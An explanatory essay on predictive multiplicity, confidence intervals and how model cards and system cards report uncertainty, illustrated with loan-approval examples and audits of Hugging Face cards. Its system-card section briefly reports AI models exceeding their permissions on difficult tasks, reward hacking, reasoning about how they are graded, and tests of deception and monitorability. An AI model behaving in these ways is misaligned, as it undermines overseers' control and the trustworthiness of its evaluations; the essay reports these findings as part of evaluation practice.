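# Reporting model uncertainty and competing models in model cards and other AI documentation

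## Model cards, their readers and the problem of competing models

A model card is a short document that describes a trained machine-learning model's intended use, measured performance and known limitations. It usually covers a single model. However, the same data can often produce many other models that perform equally well in testing but give different predictions for some people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It matters most when a model helps decide something about a person, such as a loan or a medical treatment, because the outcome may depend on which of several equally good models the developer happened to keep.

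### Building and testing a classifier

Most of the research on the problem concerns classifiers. A classifier is a rule for guessing something an organisation doesn't know about a case from what it does know. A bank, for instance, might use an applicant's income and credit history to guess whether the applicant will repay a loan. The bank or its supplier gathers past loans whose outcomes are known (the training examples), and a learning algorithm looks for a rule that fits them.

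A rule can fit old loans very well just by matching chance patterns in them, so developers hold back some of the data for testing. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that developers can do anything with the training set and then compare models on the test set. They usually summarize the results by accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right. Accuracy can mislead. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts no traffic death in the coming year, which would be right about almost everyone but useless for assessing risk.

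The yes or no usually comes from comparing a score, here the estimated probability that the applicant will repay, with a decision threshold, the score above which the bank lends. Where to put the threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* uses a made-up bank that earns $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $700 on a default. If the probability of repayment is p, the expected profit is 300p − 700(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.7. So this bank does better to refuse an applicant with a score of 0.6, even though that applicant will probably repay. A bank that only wanted the most correct predictions would set the threshold at 0.5.

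### The card and its readers

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because buyers and users of trained models had almost no information by which to judge them. One of their examples is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, among other groups. People discovered faults like these only once the systems were in use. The proposed card was a record of one to two pages, with performance figures for separate groups of people as well as for everyone together.

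"Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a wide expected readership. Developers could compare their results with other models in the same area, policymakers could learn how a system might fail people, and organisations could decide whether to adopt it. People affected by a model might use its card to "pursue remedies". These were hopes, and readers may not be able to do these things in practice.

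The EU's AI Act has since given some of these readers formal names. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*). A software firm that sells a credit model is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds its own is both. Regulators read what the provider files, and the affected person is the loan applicant.

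The list of readers from 2018 has no separate entry for the loan officer, caseworker or clinician who has a model's score and must decide about a particular person. The bank's purchasing department needs to know whether the model is good enough in general, but an accuracy figure doesn't show the loan officer whether to trust the score for that person.

### Three kinds of uncertainty about one loan

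Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a score of 0.72, just over a threshold of 0.7, and the bank approves the loan. This case involves three different uncertainties that are easy to confuse.

One is the accuracy figure itself. The bank tested its model on a limited number of past loans, and another batch would have produced a somewhat different figure. If the model got a share p of n test cases right, the standard 95% confidence interval is

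p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Course notes from Oberlin College calculate a range of 72.2% to 87.8% for 80 correct answers in 100. With 10,000 test loans and the same 80% accuracy, the formula gives 79.2% to 80.8%. These ranges are relevant only if the bank cares about loans beyond those in the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed set but not across the larger population.

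The applicant's own future is also uncertain. If the bank's scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often people repay, about 28 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.72 will default. The model has found nothing in their applications that distinguishes those 28 from the other 72. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, separates two sources of this uncertainty. Some of it comes from noise in the world, which more data of the same sort will not remove. The rest comes from learning from a finite sample, and better data or better algorithms can reduce it.

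The last uncertainty concerns the bank's choice of model. Developers make many decisions when building a model, and some are arbitrary. The standard example is the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. With another seed, the same procedure might have produced an equally accurate model that scored this applicant at 0.66, and the bank would have refused the application. Hsu and Calmon's *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) describes such a case, in which a lender's algorithm rejects an applicant whom a competing model, equally good on average, would have approved.

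One of these uncertainties can be small while another is large. A bigger test set narrows the range around 80% but doesn't change the applicant's odds of repaying. If a hundred models all score an applicant at 0.71, the decision doesn't depend on the choice of model, but the applicant still has a 29% chance of defaulting if the score is right. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that several models can agree and all be wrong. Two models might also score the same person at 0.95 and 0.30, and a loan officer who saw only one of those scores would think the case was clear.

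The research literature separates the second and third kinds less clearly than this example does. Ganesh and colleagues note that the usual mathematical definition of prediction uncertainty averages over all possible models, weighted by how probable the data make them, while multiplicity covers only the models good enough to deploy. When the uncertainty is just noise in the outcomes, they think ordinary uncertainty estimates are sufficient and a set of rival models adds little. Frohnapfel and colleagues agree that the two approaches can coincide in such cases, but add that well-calibrated models may still conflict with one another and that the exact relationship is still an open research topic. A provider that reports calibrated probabilities has therefore covered part of the problem, but it is hard to say in general how much.

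### Ten applicants and two models

A small example shows how equally accurate models can make different decisions. Suppose ten people apply for a loan, and we know that six would repay and four would default. (A real lender never learns how the loans it refuses would have turned out.)

| Applicant | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repays | refuse (wrong) | approve |
| 2 | defaults | approve (wrong) | refuse |
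| 3 | repays | approve | refuse (wrong) |
| 4 | defaults | refuse | approve (wrong) |
| 5 to 8 | repay | approve | approve |
| 9 and 10 | default | refuse | refuse |

Each model misjudges two of the ten applicants, so both are 80% accurate. Both also approve six loans, make one bad loan and turn away one good customer. Although these totals are identical, the models disagree about four applicants. For example, model A refuses applicant 1 a loan and model B grants it.

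Equally accurate models can disagree because, as Frohnapfel and colleagues stress, they can make the same number of errors about different people. Such disagreement doesn't mean the provider was careless. The maximum possible disagreement shrinks as models become more accurate. On a yes-or-no question, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so two models that are each 99% accurate can differ on at most 2 people in 100. With more than two models, the number of people affected can grow quickly. If five models each misjudged a different pair of our ten applicants, each model would be 80% accurate, but all ten applicants would be misjudged by at least one model.

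### Competing models, error tolerance and predictive multiplicity

The standard definitions come from Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They begin with a baseline model, the one a developer would normally deploy, and a class of models to search, such as all linear classifiers. They then pick an error tolerance, written ε (epsilon). The competing models are all those in the class whose error rate is no more than ε above the baseline's:

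error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

Here h₀ is the baseline and h is any other model in the class. If the baseline is wrong 20% of the time and ε is one percentage point, every model in the class with an error rate of up to 21% is a competing model. Other authors call the set of competing models the Rashomon set.

Exact ties, like the one between Models A and B above, are enough for the problem to arise. Marx and colleagues also allow some tolerance, because a model with slightly higher error on the available data may turn out to be the better one in deployment. In the loan example, 100 test cases leave the accuracy uncertain by nearly eight points either way, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that a model is better. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and a looser one can only add models to the set.

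A prediction problem exhibits predictive multiplicity when at least one competing model gives at least one person in the data a different prediction from the baseline's. Multiplicity is therefore a property of the problem (the data, the class of models and the tolerance together), not of any one model, which makes it awkward to report on a model's card. A single changed prediction is enough to meet the definition, so the more useful question is how many people multiplicity affects. Marx and colleagues measured this in eight American datasets on reoffending and pretrial release. With a tolerance of one percentage point, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions, depending on the dataset.

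### From the Rashomon effect to conflicting predictions

Statisticians had noticed long before 2020 that one dataset can support several models. McCullagh and Nelder wrote in 1989 that data will "often point with almost equal emphasis on several possible models", and told statisticians to accept it. Breiman (2001) quoted the line with approval in his essay on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling, and explained why it should concern people more than it did. He named the problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident in court.

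Breiman's simplest example is a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from a handful of variables. If the equation may use five of 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration, which together use 14 different variables. He had seen the same thing with other methods. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

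Breiman was worried about explanation. Each of his three equations gives a different account of which variables matter, and the error rates don't show which account is right. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, likewise takes Breiman to be arguing that statisticians who hope to identify the process behind their data can't tell which of many equally good models produced it. The argument barely addresses the person affected by a prediction.

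Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) precisely defined the set of good models in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. The set contains every model whose expected loss is at most ε higher than that of a reference model, which could be as simple as a flowchart already used in an emergency room. Their main question was still how much or how little a good model could rely on particular variables, such as race or sex. But they also noted that the same tools could give the range of risk predictions that good models assign to someone with particular characteristics.

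Marx and colleagues made that side issue their main subject. By 2020 many organisations, in lending and criminal justice among other fields, were building models only to predict and no longer to explain. Two classifiers can use different variables and still make the same prediction for every person in the data, which is a problem for a scientist seeking an explanation but changes no decision. When their predictions differ, the choice of model can affect whether someone gets a loan or is released. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, a 2026 paper, cites the phrase that Black and colleagues coined for this in 2022, a "crisis of justifiability", meaning that an applicant refused by one model may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would accept them.

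### One card, many possible models

Marx and colleagues concluded that developers should measure and report multiplicity just as they do test error, so that the people concerned can weigh it case by case. Frohnapfel and colleagues want providers to pass such information on to deployers. Both proposals depart from ordinary practice. Banerjee and colleagues observe that people who pick a ready-made model from an online hub such as Hugging Face often assume that the "best" one is the one with the top score.

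I find the case for telling people something fairly strong, but it isn't obvious that a card is the place to do it.

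## What a model card is meant to report

Mitchell and colleagues divide a model card into nine sections. Several call for information about uncertainty, nearly all of it about how well one finished model performs. A developer could fill in every field without mentioning any other model, even if equally accurate models disagree with the one documented.

### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues name the readers of only a few fields, so most entries in the last column below are educated guesses.

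| Section | What the developer should report | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, the training method, the licence and a contact address | Everyone, for example to spot a conflict of interest or match a known bug to a version |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Organisations deciding whether to adopt the model |
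| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and conditions (such as lighting) that could affect performance | Deployers whose customers or equipment differ from those in the test |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds and the method behind the estimates | Developers who build products on the model's output |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any preparation | Auditors and others who want to repeat the test |
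| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data | People looking for sources of bias |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Deployers, policymakers and affected people |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms and steps to reduce them | Policymakers and affected people |
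| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test, further tests to run and advice on use | Anyone about to use the model |

Developers can adapt this list to the model and withhold some information. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may keep its training methods secret, and that developers may be able to report only basic facts about the groups in a confidential training set.

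They are stricter about gaps in testing. If the developer didn't test a factor that probably matters, the card should explain why. For instance, skin type matters for face detection, but a developer may have no test photographs labelled by skin type. They also want test data to cover more than the expected users. If a model is meant for a workplace where the staff are all much alike, developers should also test it on a second dataset that includes children, elderly people and outsiders, because routine testing could miss serious faults.

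### Thresholds and error rates

A developer who uses a decision threshold should state it on the card and explain the choice. Mitchell and colleagues write that a digital card would ideally let readers move the threshold with a slider and see how performance changes.

At the bank that lends to applicants who score above 0.7, a loan officer who moved the threshold slider to 0.75 would typically see fewer defaults and more refusals of people who would have repaid. The officer could also work out that the bank would now refuse an applicant who scored 0.72. This is useful because it shows that the decision depends on where someone chose to put the threshold. But moving the slider doesn't change the applicant's score, and it can't show whether another model would have given a different one.

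For classifiers, the paper recommends listing four error rates and explaining which the developer prioritized. Model A, from the example with ten loan applicants, shows how the rates differ. A "positive" here is a prediction that the applicant will repay.

- **False positive rate:** of the four applicants who would default, the model approves one (25%).
- **False negative rate:** of the six who would repay, it refuses one (17%).
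- **False discovery rate:** of the six it approves, one defaults (17%).
- **False omission rate:** of the four it refuses, one would have repaid (25%).

People on different sides of a decision care about different error rates. In the paper's example, the operators of a surveillance system may want a low false negative rate to miss few targets, while the people under surveillance may want a low false positive rate.

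Model B has the same four rates as Model A, so their cards would not show that the models disagree about four of the ten applicants.

### Results for separate groups

Mitchell and colleagues most emphasize disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for different groups of people or conditions. They call results for one characteristic, such as sex, "unitary" and results for a combination, such as age and sex, "intersectional".

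A failed lawsuit from 1976 shows why combinations of sex and race matter. Emma DeGraffenreid and others claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Because the judges looked at sex and race separately, they missed that Black women were hired for neither job.

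Group results can also show that two equally accurate models treat people differently. Suppose applicants 1 and 2 are women and applicants 3 and 4 are men. Model A then makes errors only about women and Model B only about men, and anyone with both cards would notice. If all four applicants are women, however, each model makes two errors about women and none about men, so the cards match again. Group results show the disagreement only when the two models' errors are distributed differently across the groups that the developer reports.

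### The smile detector and the toxicity classifier

One of the paper's two completed cards describes a neural network that detects smiles in photographs, which researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built in 2018. They intended it for uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures or finding smiling photos automatically, and they warn against using it to detect emotions. They tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, with a threshold of 0.5. The card gives all four error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals.

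The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, meaning that when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong unusually often. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that further training on images of older men might help to balance the results. The card lists as a caveat that the results don't cover race or skin type, although earlier research had linked these to uneven error rates.

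The other card covers a classifier from Perspective API, a service built by Google's Jigsaw unit. The classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The test used artificial sentences that differed only in the identity term, so any difference in performance came from that term. Version 1 did badly on several terms, including "lesbian" and "gay". Version 5, which followed work to reduce this bias, performed more evenly across the terms.

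The performance measure on this card is pinned AUC. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, and the pinned version measures this for each group against a background of comments about other groups. It needs no threshold. The card's metrics section lists neither a threshold nor confidence intervals, so even the paper's own examples differ in how they handle uncertainty.

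The toxicity card is also the only one of the two that shows two models side by side. Mitchell and colleagues use the comparison to argue that developers should update the card with every release. One version is clearly better, though, so the card doesn't compare models that Jigsaw might equally well have chosen. The card also summarizes the results for each identity term, so a reader can't tell how many comments the two versions would classify differently.

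### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose the bank's model is right about 800 of 1,000 test cases. The standard formula gives

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.80 ± 0.025

so the card can report 80% accuracy with a 95% confidence interval of 77.5% to 82.5%. If the bank drew many new batches of 1,000 loans and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on loans of that kind.

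Splitting the results by group makes the intervals wider. If the 1,000 cases divide evenly into ten combinations of sex and age, each has only 100 cases, and the interval around 80% is nearly eight points either way. A six-point gap between two such groups could easily be due to chance. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider intervals especially important for disaggregated results, although they ask for them only "when possible".

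The smile detector's intervals come from bootstrap resampling, which replaces the formula with a simulation. In the usual version, a computer draws a new test set of the same size from the existing one, with some cases appearing more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the error rate using the model's original prediction for each photograph, repeats the process many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

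Both methods assume that the test cases resemble the cases the model will meet in use. If a recession changes who repays, the interval of 77.5% to 82.5% may be badly wrong. They also assume that the developer didn't use the same test to choose the model. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for scientists who use machine learning, warns that picking the best of several models on the test set can make its performance look too good. If the bank tried 20 models that were all really 80% accurate, and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 82.4% on average, near the top of that interval. Real models share many of their errors, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller, but a reader who doesn't know how many models the bank tried can't allow for it.

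Even a valid interval doesn't show whether another model would decide a given person's case differently. The formula uses only the number of test cases and the share the model got right. Two models that each misjudge 200 of the 1,000 applicants therefore get identical intervals, whether they disagree on none of them or on 400.

The field "approaches to uncertainty and variability" comes closer. Here the developer should explain how the estimates were made, and Mitchell and colleagues give "average of 5 runs" and "10-fold cross-validation" as examples. If a run means training the model again with a new random seed, five runs produce five models. In 10-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the data into ten parts and trains ten models, testing each on a different part that was left out of its training. With either procedure, the developer has already trained some of the models needed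 to check whether individual predictions change from one model to another.

However, the card needs to report only the average of their accuracy, perhaps with a measure of spread. Suppose five training runs all score between 79.8% and 80.2%. Accuracy is stable across the runs, but any two of the five models could still give different predictions for up to about 40% of people. Cross-validation also tests each person with only one of the ten models, so it doesn't compare two models on the same person unless the developer adds that step.

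### Comparing models by their cards

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that if model cards became standard, potential users could compare models "in a well-informed way". This is plausible for a bank choosing between two suppliers. It could, for example, compare the models' error rates for older applicants, or rule out a model that its developer never meant for business loans.

A comparison of two suppliers' models is fair only if both suppliers used similar test data and the same measures. A credit model will look more accurate if its developer tests it on easy cases. Inconsistent layout is a smaller obstacle. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found information about how to use a model under 97 different section names. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found that, for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark (a standard test),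 only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely check one organisation's figure against another's.

Better standards could fix much of this, but they would still cover only the models that developers publish. The bank's supplier may have trained dozens of candidates and kept one, and the others would have no cards. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which examines medical uses, observes that developers typically deploy a single model and commonly don't consider the equally valid alternatives. The rejected candidates are among the most relevant comparisons for predictive multiplicity, because the supplier could have sold the bank any of the equally accurate ones.

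A bank with access to two suppliers' models could run both on its past applicants and count how often they disagree. The models' cards would be of little help with this. The bank can't make this comparison with candidate models that a supplier has deleted or kept private.

Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that cards could soon be standardised well enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. They saw cards as one tool among many and suggested outside audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and more feedback from users.

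*FactSheets* (Arnold et al., 2018), a proposal for documenting AI services, argues that suppliers shouldn't choose their own measures and test conditions, because they may pick ones that make the product look good. Under the proposal, suppliers could add test results to a factsheet later but could not remove any. These rules would make selective reporting harder, at least for the released service. An auditor with access to a model can repeat its accuracy test, but can't tell from the model alone how many others the developer trained or how they differed.

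### What other templates ask about uncertainty

Several other templates cover information that model cards leave out. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) covers the data. Two newer proposals are for models that generate text or images. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of test results for general-purpose models. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) proposes a "Fairness Card" that records how a model was tested for bias.

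| Template | Information about uncertainty | Closest thing to results from alternative models |
|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Whether the sample is representative; errors, noise and missing information | A link to papers or systems that use the dataset |
| *FactSheets* | Performance guarantees or bounds; expected performance on new or different data | How much performance changed with each update |
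| REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues | Confidence intervals or similar estimates, and how the researchers calculated them | Descriptions of all models trained, and how the researchers chose the one they report |
| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | The prompting method behind each score, but no field for intervals | None |
| Fairness Cards, by Vladimirova and colleagues | Random seeds, number of samples, uncertainty intervals and the result for the worst-off group | Comparison of successive versions |

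None of the five covers how often an equally accurate model would give a person a different result. The *FactSheets* question about updates comes fairly close, since retraining a service produces a new model. But a supplier could truthfully answer that accuracy stayed at 80% even if the update had reversed the decisions for hundreds of applicants.

Fairness Cards have the most demanding rules about uncertainty, and an experiment by Vladimirova and colleagues shows why they are needed. The researchers had one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 short texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, using four kinds of prompt. They then searched the texts for 12 words they associated with stereotypes, such as "submissive". The match rate for the worst-affected group was 23% when the model continued a story, but the highest rate was 4% when it wrote a human resources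 memo. An auditor using a 5% threshold would flag all four groups with the story prompts and none with the memo prompts. In a smaller run with fixed prompts, changing only the random seed moved the worst group's rate between 9.4% and 12.5%.

The seed in this experiment controls the randomness when a trained model generates text, so changing it doesn't produce a new model, as changing the training seed does. Vladimirova and colleagues vary the test and keep the model fixed, whereas studies of predictive multiplicity do the reverse. Their argument still applies well to those studies. If a reasonable but arbitrary choice can reverse a result, readers need to know about the choice.

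EvalCards are much lighter. Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Gemini Flash 2.0, and none of the scores has an interval. They want reports to be easy to write and don't want to make developers run tests that need excessive computing power. The concern about computing power is a reasonable objection to asking for alternative versions of a large language model, which would be very expensive to train. The objection is much weaker for a credit model that a bank can retrain in minutes.

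REFORMS comes closest to addressing the problem. Its guidance on choosing a model mentions predictive multiplicity by name, and its guidance on uncertainty covers how randomness in the training data, test data or training process can affect performance. Researchers who followed the checklist would describe the candidate models they rejected, which a model card doesn't require. They still wouldn't have to report how many of those candidates were equally accurate, or how many people received conflicting predictions.

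The checklist is also for scientific research. Kapoor and colleagues exclude "predictive analytics", meaning models that organisations use for practical prediction rather than to gain scientific insight. This would normally exclude a bank's credit model.

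## What published model cards and system cards contain

Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2.6 million models in February 2026. Researchers have audited these cards several times and found that developers usually describe a model's design and test scores but write much less about its risks and limits.

The audits contain less information about uncertainty, because the researchers mostly didn't look for it. The five recent audits include no count of how many cards contain confidence intervals or results from competing models. They also cover only public models. A credit model that a software firm sells to a bank may never appear on a public hub, so the audits are indirect evidence about its documentation.

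### Audits of cards on Hugging Face

In the best-known early audit, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards in 2024. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among those that developers completed least often.

*AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, examined 100 cards and coded 11 categories of content in each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards had something on the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65% had something on safety testing, though it was often superficial. More than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can make sense of the model's outputs.

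The same researchers scored the public documentation of 50 models on a weighted scale, with three language models voting on each item. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The documentation lost the most points on tests of deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200 (50 models at 4 points each). No item on the scale covers confidence intervals or repeated tests, so a developer could get full marks without reporting either.

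In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) closely read ten model cards and compared them with 43 requirements drawn mainly from ethical guidelines for AI. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The researchers found information on only 13 requirements across the five praised cards and 11 across the five trending ones.

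None of the ten cards met the requirement to describe trade-offs between design goals, such as accuracy and fairness. A bank might choose one of several equally accurate models because its errors fall more evenly on men and women, or because it is easier to explain. If the card doesn't describe these trade-offs, a reader can't tell that the bank chose among competing models. Ten cards are too few to show that developers never explain such choices, but half of these were supposed to be good examples.

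For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and searched their cards for words related to safety. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card of some kind, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model.

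A keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often contain only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone tested the model or when it failed. Such warnings are of little use to deployers.

### Why the counts differ

The audits give very different answers to what looks like one question, namely how many cards address ethics or safety.

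| Share of cards | What the researchers counted | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8% | A section on ethics | 61,665 cards | An earlier study cited by Xu and colleagues |
| About 60% | Any material on bias and fairness | 100 cards | *AI Transparency Atlas* |
| 75.2% | Fields specific to safety | 500 most-downloaded models | Chae and colleagues |
| 36.6% | At least one keyword about harmful bias | The same 500 models | Chae and colleagues |

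Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. For example, a card with one sentence about bias under "Limitations" has some material on bias but no ethics section. The last two rows cover the same 500 models, yet one figure is twice the other. The samples also differ. A count of tens of thousands of cards includes many obscure models with hardly any documentation, which may be why evaluation was among the least complete sections in 2024 but appeared in more than 90% of the cards in the smaller sample.

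Researchers seem to disagree about whether popular models have better cards. Chae and colleagues found that a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords its card contained. The developer mattered more; Meta and Google used more of these keywords than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. But *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that popular models consistently had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to papers and software.

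Both findings can be true. Wu and colleagues measured length and format, and a developer can double the length of a card by adding installation instructions and nothing about risks. They also covered a much wider range of popularity, comparing the top 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%, whereas Chae and colleagues looked for differences among 500 models that were all popular. Even the unpopular models in the larger study were a select group, because the researchers dropped every model with fewer than two "likes", which removed 93% of those still in the sample at that stage.

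It isn't clear that longer cards make models popular. A large company can afford both a good model and someone to write about it.

Some of the information that seems missing from cards is in other documents. Xu and colleagues examined 26 models that write code, looking for evidence on 20 topics such as consent, wages and emissions. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each topic and supplied a supporting passage for every yes. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the cards alone and 2.82 when the researchers included the documents the cards referred to. For instance, all 26 cards lacked Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, but the research paper for one of the models, OLMo 2 7B, reports about 52 tonnes.

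Including the linked documents reversed the trend in disclosure between successive releases. Using only the cards, Xu and colleagues found 14 large declines and 7 large improvements. With the linked documents, they found 7 declines and 16 improvements.

The same is probably true of uncertainty, since a developer may describe five training runs in a paper and put only the average on the card. An audit of cards alone would then make the developer look less open than it is. But information in a linked paper is harder for a buyer to use. Xu and colleagues found that some linked documents described a different model or version, so a reader following the link could get the wrong figures.

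### System cards from the large laboratories

The laboratories that build the most capable general-purpose models publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 28 pages on monitorability, or how well people or other programs can detect misbehaviour by watching the model. It has about one page on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

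Laboratories often compare new models with earlier ones in what they publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the same model, compares it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) compares the new models with version 5.1, including on speed.

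To judge the 6.9-point difference on OSWorld 2.0, a reader needs to know the number of tasks. Suppose there were 400, each either passed or failed, and the two models' results were independent. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.726 × 0.274 / 400 + 0.657 × 0.343 / 400) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points, so the lead would only just stand out from chance. With 100 tasks the margin would be nearly 13 points. Giving both models the same tasks can narrow it. Repeated runs are useful for a different reason, because a model that completes a task once may fail on the next attempt.

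OpenAI's launch page also describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI normally adds, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Even if a model fails in none of n independent attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 6% for 50 attempts. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section, saying that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

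A model's score can also depend on its settings. Many models now have an effort level, which controls how much they reason before answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic first gave this as "max effort" and corrected it to "high effort" two days later. The error could have led a customer to pay for extra reasoning that made the results worse. Naming only the best setting can also mislead readers because some of its lead may be luck, as can happen when someone picks the best of 20 candidate models on a test set.

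Anthropic also corrected figures in three sections that were labelled "Mythos" but should have been labelled "Fable". The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Fable's extra safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology. A biologist therefore needs to know which of the two a score belongs to.

System cards have some strengths that ordinary model cards lack. The GPT-6 Astra card includes results from two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for Fable 5.2 includes a report by the evaluator METR. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model had reached a given level of biological risk from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers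 see which results affected the decision.

*AI Transparency Atlas* reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 3, an earlier model, has detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety testing. It found the most extensive safety tests in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole, including investigations of "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. These differences make the documents hard to compare.

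As with the two versions of the toxicity classifier, comparing a model with its weaker predecessor can't reveal predictive multiplicity. Neither can comparing it with its checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on "metagaming" during training, when a model reasons about how it will be graded. Results like these can show how a behaviour developed, but not what an equally good alternative model would have done.

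### Why the gaps persist

Good documentation takes a lot of work. *AI Transparency Atlas* points out that engineers, safety staff and communications staff each hold part of the information and usually work separately. Developers in a hurry to release a model tend to put off writing the card. Developers who write one must choose among several overlapping templates, with no agreed minimum for what a card must contain.

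Developers of closed models also worry that details about data or training methods would help their competitors. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training recipe, but a weak one for leaving out uncertainty. A confidence interval reveals almost nothing about how a company trained its model, and the same is true of the share of people whose predictions change when the company retrains it.

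Disclosure is mostly voluntary, and outsiders have few practical ways to check whether a card is complete. Chae and colleagues add that the EU and Californian rules on disclosing safety risks apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. In their download data, heavily used models don't have noticeably better safety documentation than others in the top 500, which suggests that market pressure doesn't make up for the limited regulation.

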